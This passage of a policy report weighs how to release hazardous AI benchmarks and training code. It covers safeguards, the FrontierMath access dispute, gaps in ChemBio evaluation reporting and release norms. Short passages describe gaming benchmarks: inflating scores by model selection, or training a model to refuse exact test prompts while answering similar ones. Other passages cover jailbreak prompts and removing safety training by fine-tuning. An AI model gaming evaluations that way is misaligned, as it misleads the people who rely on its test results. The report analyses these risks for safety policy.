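T is 1 if the model chose the right tool and 0 otherwise. F₁ is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's entries that are correct and recall R is the share of the correct entries that the model found. If a command needs two options and the model gives one correctly and one incorrectly, P, R and F₁ are all 0.5. If everything else is right, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.83.

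Such a score also works as a training reward. It gives partial credit, so a model can improve on commands it never gets completely right, and training doesn't require hosting a simulated computer. Using one high-end processor, the team raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter security model from 71.7% to 79.2%, one point below that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters.

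The data and training code are public. The team's precautions are a non-commercial license, guidelines for responsible use, and a restriction to single commands, with no complete attacks. The license may deter companies, but criminals can ignore it. The team reasons that the data comes from public manuals and contains no new attack techniques. On the NeurIPS checklist, it answered "yes" to the question about safeguards. *LEAD*, which also released its files without access restrictions, answered "no", so the answer is a poor indicator of how well a release is protected.

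Open release still seems reasonable because the marginal risk is low. Training raised the share of commands the model got exactly right without documentation from 19.7% to 32.2%. The untrained model got 67.2% right when given a list of 20 possible tools with their manuals, so an attacker would gain more by pasting manuals into the prompt than by training on KaliBench. The same kind of reward would be more worrying in a benchmark of complete attacks, where no manual contains the answer.

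### Technical safeguards and their weaknesses

Developers protect benchmarks to keep the items out of training data, so that scores stay meaningful, and to keep hazardous material away from people who might misuse it. Several common safeguards serve only the first purpose.

| Safeguard | Keeps items out of training data? | Stops deliberate misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Only if AI developers search for it and copies retain it | No |
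| Encrypted archive with a public password | Yes, against automatic scrapers | No |
| Held-out set | Yes, until the items leak | Yes, but only for the items held out |
| Gated download | Usually, until an approved user reposts the file | Partly, depending on how well someone checks applicants |
| Redacted example | Yes, for the details removed | Partly, because an expert may be able to fill the gaps |

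A canary string is a unique marker placed in a benchmark's files. AI developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone copies or translates the questions without the marker. The marker can easily be lost when a dataset absorbs test questions from other datasets, as Caco-1.3M did. Someone looking for hazardous material could also search for the string.

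GPQA released its questions in a password-protected archive and published the password in the accompanying instructions. A program that collects web pages and opens ordinary compressed files can't read the archive, but any person can. This prevents accidental training on the questions with almost no effort, until somebody reposts them as plain text. The method was not meant to stop deliberate training, and OpenAI used GPQA's biology questions in its simulated attack.

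Held-out sets give stronger protection, but testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI entered problems from its FrontierMath benchmark into the system being tested and collected the answers itself, while the system's developers agreed not to look at the problems or the work in progress. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. This arrangement is better than giving the developers the benchmark file, but it still relies on them keeping their word.

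Gated downloads can fail if an applicant lies or an approved user shares the file. They also achieve little if the material is available elsewhere. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) offers its 1,554 requests for malicious software only to "bona fide researchers". The requests all come from four public benchmarks, and the code that combines and filters them is public too, so a rejected applicant could probably rebuild most of the collection. The gate may keep the collection away from scrapers, but it does little to prevent misuse. A stricter gate might conflict with NeurIPS's requirement of quick and broad access.

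When a pathogen's name is redacted with a placeholder, readers can still see what kind of question a test contains, but a specialist may guess the name. Removing enough detail to prevent this may leave an example from which other readers learn very little.

### Who benefits from a private benchmark

FrontierMath isn't hazardous, but its history shows that an AI developer can have access to a benchmark that is withheld from the public. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write hard problems with answers that a program can check. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* recounts that the first version of Epoch AI's paper, in November 2024, did not mention who had funded the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding the same day. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and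 Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50.

OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train on the material, and its staff said they had not used it to guide o3's development. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* says OpenAI probably kept to the agreement, but argues that access can help a company even without training on the problems. For example, a company could use them to check whether a program that scores a model's reasoning steps works on difficult mathematics. A commenter adds that machine learning research consists largely of trying many things and keeping what works, so a good test speeds it up.

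Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that would each solve 25% of such problems on average, and it tests them all on the same 250 problems. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 29% on average. Choosing that version inflates the published score by about four points, even though no version has trained on the problems. If some versions are better, the test also helps the company find them.

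Another commenter doubts that the advantage was large, because OpenAI could have made its own test set or hired mathematicians with little delay. The author concedes that this might not have taken much longer. Later results support the commenter. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% on the benchmark and OpenAI's latest models were only slightly ahead. Anthropic did not own the questions, so owning them can't have been essential to doing well.

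A holdout set makes cheating easier to detect, but 50 questions is a small sample. If a model solves about half of the problems, its scores on the 250 visible and 50 hidden questions would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A company could gain ten points from seeing the visible questions without leaving clear evidence.

*First Proof* (2026) notes that FrontierMath is private apart from 12 examples, and that its automatically checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning. A company with access to a private hazardous benchmark might similarly use its virology questions to check whether a model had lost a dangerous ability, or to improve that ability. If the benchmark tested refusals, the company could train a model to decline the exact prompts while still answering similar ones. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers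 could train with BioTIER in mind, and they have kept a hold-out set to detect this. They also disclose that several AI companies helped fund the benchmark, and state that funders had no role in its content.

### What outsiders cannot check

When a benchmark is private, the public depends on companies to report their scores properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported chemical and biological tests of three models in spring 2025. It used STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to judge such tests. For 16 of the 23 criteria it counted, at least one company met the criterion fully or partly. No company met the other seven.

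None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts, which is important for judging the risk.

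Small differences in method can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to choose one answer to each question. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct option, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader without access to the questions could not have discovered the difference between the two models.

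Google's report omitted expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The model had an advantage on the virology test because the experts had taken it in the harder format.

Most of this missing information isn't hazardous. A company can publish the number of questions, the answer format and the experts' scores without helping anyone make a weapon. The authors also recommend publishing one example question, with the pathogen's name removed if necessary, and having an independent party verify details too sensitive to publish. They examined only three reports, all from 2025, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

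Independent testers can further reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. SecureBio keeps BioTIER's prompts restricted but publishes refusal rates in a public tracker, using the same questions for every company's models. It tested 52 models and later retested four. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous prompts in the first test and 73.5% in the second. Readers of a single report at launch would have missed this change. The public still has to trust SecureBio's choice of questions and its grading, but it doesn't have to rely on each company's account of its own model.

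## Release norms proposed by laboratories, research communities and governments

Developers of hazardous benchmarks have mostly had to invent their own release rules. Since 2019, laboratories, nonprofits and universities have proposed more general ones, and a few laws now address the same material. Most proposals concern whole models, so it isn't obvious how they apply to the smaller files that accompany a paper on reasoning. Three such files are useful test cases: a knights-and-knaves puzzle generator, a general reinforcement learning script, and a set of virology questions with answers.

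### Release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

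OpenAI then adopted staged release, publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timeline: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four outside research groups worked with OpenAI during this period. The standard agreement required partners to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

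The partners' results were mixed. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, using four ideologies as examples.

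OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, most of whom seemed to know little about machine learning, but no clear case of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so withholding the model had apparently drawn attention to its dangers.

Nine months without visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or capable groups may have used it unnoticed. The delay also did much less to restrict access once two students at Brown University published a similar model. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a full test case. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at around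 $20.

Delaying a release is useful only if someone can do something with the time, and for the puzzle generator there is nothing to do. Developers of a training script could use a few weeks to test refusals and add safety examples if necessary. Staged release suits the virology questions badly because it normally ends in full publication, and the answers would be about as dangerous after nine months as before. It would help only if the developers gave more experts access at each stage and never released the questions to the public.

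GPT-2 is also a precedent for withholding code. OpenAI's timeline for the later stages lists models, sample outputs, part of the dataset and a detection tool, but no training code. The students succeeded without that code, as the *Logic-RL* team later did without DeepSeek's.

### Review before publication

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report the likely consequences of their work and the computing power it took, and discuss those consequences routinely. Research leaders should review projects early and commend people who identify risks. Conferences should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate panel of experts from several fields decide what to do about dangerous papers. The panel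 could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code access limited to vetted people.

The Partnership separates these two reviews because assessing a paper's dangers and planning how to reduce them takes different expertise from judging its merit and rigor. It also warns against basing the decision only on the risks that authors describe, since they might then hide serious ones for fear of rejection.

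Authors should write more about risks when their paper contributes more. A paper that makes a small advance could cite an earlier discussion of the same risks. This would suit the puzzle generator, and conference checklists already allow something similar. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a harmless coding benchmark, answered the NeurIPS question on safeguards with "N/A" and a one-sentence reason. A paper that releases a training script could cite the experiments on refusals and report its own test. But a set of virology questions can be hazardous even if its scientific contribution is minor, so it would need the separate panel.

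It is less clear how the panel would find it. The Partnership suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, like laboratory biosafety levels, and offers an incomplete list of warning signs. The signs include techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable, research involving vulnerable communities, major advances in contentious fields, radical departures from common model designs, and the impersonation of humans. The list doesn't mention weapons or pathogens, so a reviewer who followed it literally might examine an original training method more closely than a virology test.

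Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes a numerical method. Each reviewer scores the likelihood of every relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiplies each score by a weight for how dangerous the consequences would be, and adds the results. The conference then averages the reviewers' totals:

total risk = average over reviewers of (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …),

where w is a risk's weight and s its score. A paper above a fixed threshold could face rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

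As an invented example, suppose weaker refusals have a weight of 2, dangerous skills 5 and hazardous facts 10. A well-informed reviewer might give the puzzle generator 0 on all three. The training script might score 3, 1 and 0, for a weighted total of 11, and the virology questions 0, 2 and 4, for a total of 50. A threshold of 20 would stop only the virology questions, which seems right.

Averaging reviewers' scores can hide a danger that only one of them recognizes. If the one reviewer of three who knows virology gives a set of questions a total of 50 and the other two give it 0, the average is about 17, and the questions pass. Using the highest total would catch them, but it would also let one anxious reviewer hold up a harmless paper. The institute accepts that its method could wrongly rate something as low-risk.

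The institute also wants publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, so that outsiders can check for bias. This is a sensible protection for most papers, but listing the virology questions would point malicious readers to the material that reviewers had tried to contain. The Partnership similarly notes that a discussion of misuse could guide attackers, and suggests redacting parts of it before publication.

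Companies can bypass conferences. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues therefore recommend in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI laboratories set up their own review boards, drawn from their safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before publishing. They also recommend storing withheld findings in private repositories with time stamps. A researcher who delayed publishing a new training method could later prove who had found it first, which removes one reason to publish quickly. A board of employees would still have trouble convincing outsiders that it had put safety before the company's interests.

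### A board that reviews requests for access

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, propose that a board review the people who want access to a model, rather than the paper. A developer would announce which models were available for research, and an outside researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal stating the goals, the access needed and how they would manage ethical and security risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess it. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would make the final decision. The Stanford team hoped that common norms would emerge from a series of such cases.

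An earlier Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who got early access. One purpose was to reassure auditors that they wouldn't lose access for publishing unflattering results. The 2022 proposal gives auditors less protection because the developer can overrule the board, although it would have to do so openly.

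Liang and colleagues classify code and data as indirect assets, which help people build a model, as opposed to direct assets, which let people use an existing one. They also count a detailed paper as a form of release, but note that in practice a paper is rarely enough to reproduce a model.

Reviewing every user of a puzzle generator would not be worthwhile, because the file is harmless and 1,000 applicants would require 3,000 reviews. Reviewing the users of a popular training script would take as much work for little more benefit. Board review suits the virology questions much better, since only a limited number of laboratories and testers need them and each can explain why. A board would also settle who judges the applications, which *BioDisclose* left open. No such board appears to exist for foundation models, but a biosecurity organization could use the same procedure for benchmarks.

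### Access without a copy

Even vetted users can leak the files they are given. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should let people use an AI system without giving them the information needed to copy or modify it. Developers usually do this by keeping the model on their own servers, where they can check who uses it, monitor requests and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

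Shevlane mainly argues that withholding part of the information works badly for technology, because people who know too little can't use the technology at all, and those who know enough to use it well can also use it for harm. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could either do nothing with the model or find substitute code online and get its full abilities.

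Shevlane writes about trained models but adds that the principles could extend to the software used to train them. A company can offer a training script as a fine-tuning service, screen the customers' data and test the resulting models. Researchers who want to study or improve the training method would learn little from it. The approach achieves nothing for the puzzle generator, because users want the puzzles themselves, and providing them through a website still releases them.

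Structured access works best for the virology questions, because the owner can run them on a developer's model and return only a score. As with FrontierMath, the owner may still have to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has adopted similar rules for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results but omits the exact prompts, reusable templates, detailed settings and code. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the underlying evidence under controlled conditions. The consortium wants to avoid spreading working attacks and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Because the attacks are known techniques from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions,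 withholding these details probably does more to prevent tuning than to prevent misuse.

### Scales of openness

Several writers have tried to describe the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) distinguish what researchers release, when, and to whom. The virology team could apply all three distinctions by publishing its scoring code immediately, giving the questions only to vetted testers, and reconsidering that restriction later.

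*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers share by how available it makes a capability. From least to most available, the levels are an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a finished product. Each level requires less skill from outsiders than the one before.

The scale is useful for deciding how much of one project to share, but misleading for comparing projects. The puzzle generator is source code, near the top, while the virology questions would count as training data, two levels lower. Restricting files by their position on the scale would therefore protect the puzzle generator more closely than the virology questions. Hagendorff avoids this by separately assessing how large the possible harm is, how soon it could occur and how much skill it requires.

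Any choice on such a scale involves a tradeoff. At an event on open models hosted by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), one speaker said that very open release makes a model harder to steer afterward, while very closed release reduces what the wider community can learn.

### The case for releasing everything

Some groups favor publishing everything by default. Ai2, the nonprofit that makes the Olmo models, publishes their weights, training data and code. According to Liang and colleagues, supporters of broadly open release include EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, and the BigScience project led by Hugging Face.

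Their reasons overlap with those the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists for open models: faster innovation, less market concentration, more transparency and less inequality. EleutherAI also argued in 2021 that safety researchers outside large companies needed large models to study, and that others would soon build such models anyway. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, since its business depends on people sharing models and datasets.

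In a response to draft US guidelines on misuse, scholars at Stanford HAI and two other Stanford centers urged the government to ensure that open release continues unless there is evidence of marginal risk. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. It correctly favors releasing the puzzle generator, because there is no evidence that doing so adds risk. It probably also favors publishing the training script, because attackers already have good alternatives.

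The rule is less suitable for the virology questions. Measuring their marginal risk would mean testing whether they help novices with dangerous work, which is expensive and itself hazardous. A lack of evidence of risk would then be only weak evidence of safety, but the rule would still favor publication. For material like this, it makes more sense to ask the authors to justify full release.

Groups that favor openness have sometimes restricted what they release. Solaiman and colleagues report that in 2019 the Allen Institute, now Ai2, and the University of Washington released Grover, a model that could write fake news, in stages, while Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. Connor Leahy, a student who later co-founded EleutherAI, planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The license for BigScience's model BLOOM prohibited a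 list of harmful uses. The *Deep Ignorance* team, which included EleutherAI researchers, withheld the hazardous documents it had filtered out. Even strong supporters of openness thus seem to accept that some data should stay private.

Another speaker at the Stanford event said that the open-source community had often policed risky practices well. The record is less reassuring in research on AI agents that attack computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on such agents. Half released source code or prompts, and only four of those 27 described specific countermeasures, such as reporting flaws, restricting access or giving defenders advice about language models. The papers that released material were also more likely to acknowledge dual use (70%, compared with 44% of the others). The numbers are small, but they suggest that authors can recognize a risk without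 changing what they publish.

### What laboratories do now

The large laboratories have said more about publishing research in general than about releasing datasets or scripts. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it generally sought to share its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. Google would weigh the benefits against the harm and consider how unusual the work was and whether the risks could be reduced. The puzzle generator would quickly pass such a review because it is not unusual.

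By 2023, some laboratories had become more wary of publishing openly. Wasil and colleagues report that Anthropic said it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry's open publishing might have to end. By Anthropic's reasoning, a new training script is the most sensitive of the three files, even if it is of no use to criminals, because competitors could use it to build better models.

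OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute mostly share general evaluation tools and keep much of their most hazardous test material private, which is roughly what the evidence supports. OpenAI has published benchmarks such as MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine learning competitions. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool for auditing models' behavior, and Google DeepMind has released some of its own hacking challenges. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. However, OpenAI has withheld internal biology data, and Anthropic has withheld its 33 questions on biological weapons. None of the four organizations seems to have a detailed public rule for deciding which evaluation code and datasets to release.

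It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding a training method for safety or commercial reasons, because doing so slows down competitors either way. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that legitimate caution can look the same as protecting intellectual property. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had both motives for restricting access to GPT-3. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, some critics called the GPT-2 decision futile or a way to create hype.

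Safety is a convincing reason to withhold virology answers, which are dangerous in anyone's hands and have little commercial value, but a much less convincing reason to withhold an ordinary training script when similar ones are already public. A company can make a safety claim more credible by letting independent experts inspect the material under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI did with METR. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that established procedures would make it harder for laboratories to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

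Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes the case for releasing Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters for writing and reasoning about code. It compares the model's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology with those of three open-weight models that were already available, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Given ten attempts at each of 40 professional hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release would add no frontier risk beyond what was already present.

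This is a clear use of marginal risk, but Meta left out malicious fine-tuning, which it said it intended to test in future. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open-weight model, since one expert can modify the model and share the result with everyone else. Some models also described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. Fine-tuning could remove that effect. The conclusion may still be right, because attackers could fine-tune the three other models too.

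Meta's method only partly applies to the three files. A team can compare its puzzle generator with Reasoning Gym in an afternoon, and its training script with other public scripts nearly as easily. To assess the virology questions, it would have to train a model on them and compare it with one trained on public material. The Code World Model tests measured the model's capabilities and did not cover what someone could build with the code Meta released alongside it.

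### Laws that cover data and code

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but has no separate rules for publishing a benchmark or training script. It requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems to give the systems' makers technical help and information under a written agreement, but exempts anyone who publishes tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source license. It also excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research. A university that published any of the three files would therefore normally have no duties under the Act. This applies even to the virology questions, because the exemption depends on the license and the kind of component, not the subject.

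The rules for models are stricter. Developers of general-purpose open-weight models are exempt from some of the technical documentation that developers of closed models must prepare for regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must also evaluate and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than it takes to fine-tune a small model on puzzles. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. They affect public datasets only indirectly, for instance when a developer has to describe what it trained on.

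US export controls can cover software and technical information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations exclude most unclassified information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including material on a public website. They also exclude most results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The exceptions include some encryption software. The puzzle generator and the training script would ordinarily fall outside these controls once public.

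The exclusion for published information can discourage caution with the virology questions. If the answers contained controlled information about producing a listed pathogen, sending them privately to a vetted colleague abroad might require a license, while posting them publicly might not, because they would then count as published. The exclusion protects open science and wasn't designed to determine what is safe to publish. WMDP's developers had good reason to consult lawyers as well as biologists. Other laws may still apply. For example, it is a federal crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for violence.

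### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Only some of the proposals say anything specific about benchmarks or training code.

| Source | Datasets and benchmarks | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Withheld the training data, then released part | Withheld the training code but released sampling code |
| Partnership on AI | No specific rule | Suggests limiting risky code to vetted people |
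| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | No specific rule; reviewers score models | No specific rule |
| Liang and colleagues | An indirect asset that a developer could share after review | Same as for data |
| Shevlane | Focuses on trained models | Could extend the approach to training software |
| Hagendorff | Gives training data its own level | Gives pseudocode and source code separate levels |
| Maple and colleagues | Withhold prompts and templates | Withhold the code behind the attacks |
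| Meta on Code World Model | Uses benchmarks to test the model | Released code but tested only the model |

All of these sources treat partial release as an option. None gives a good reason to restrict the puzzle generator, but most would support restricting the virology questions if reviewers recognized the hazard.

The proposed norms conflict most over control and transparency. Montreal's public list of rejected papers would expose unfair decisions, while the MLCommons rules withhold the details of attacks from the public. Liang and colleagues let the developer make the final decision, whereas the Partnership on AI wants conferences to have independent expertise. People also disagree about how much conditions of use can achieve. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models respond to hacking requests, relies on licensing, warnings and a restriction to lawful safety research. Criminals can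 ignore these measures as easily as they can ignore KaliBench's license.

The proposals differ most on the training script. Supporters of openness would publish it so that others can check and improve the work, while Anthropic's 2023 position would favor withholding a script that advanced the state of the art. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about the risks, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects those systems soon may want researchers to practice restraint now, even on files that do little harm. But withholding an ordinary script would deprive students and small laboratories of a useful tool, and anyone determined to misuse one could download another.
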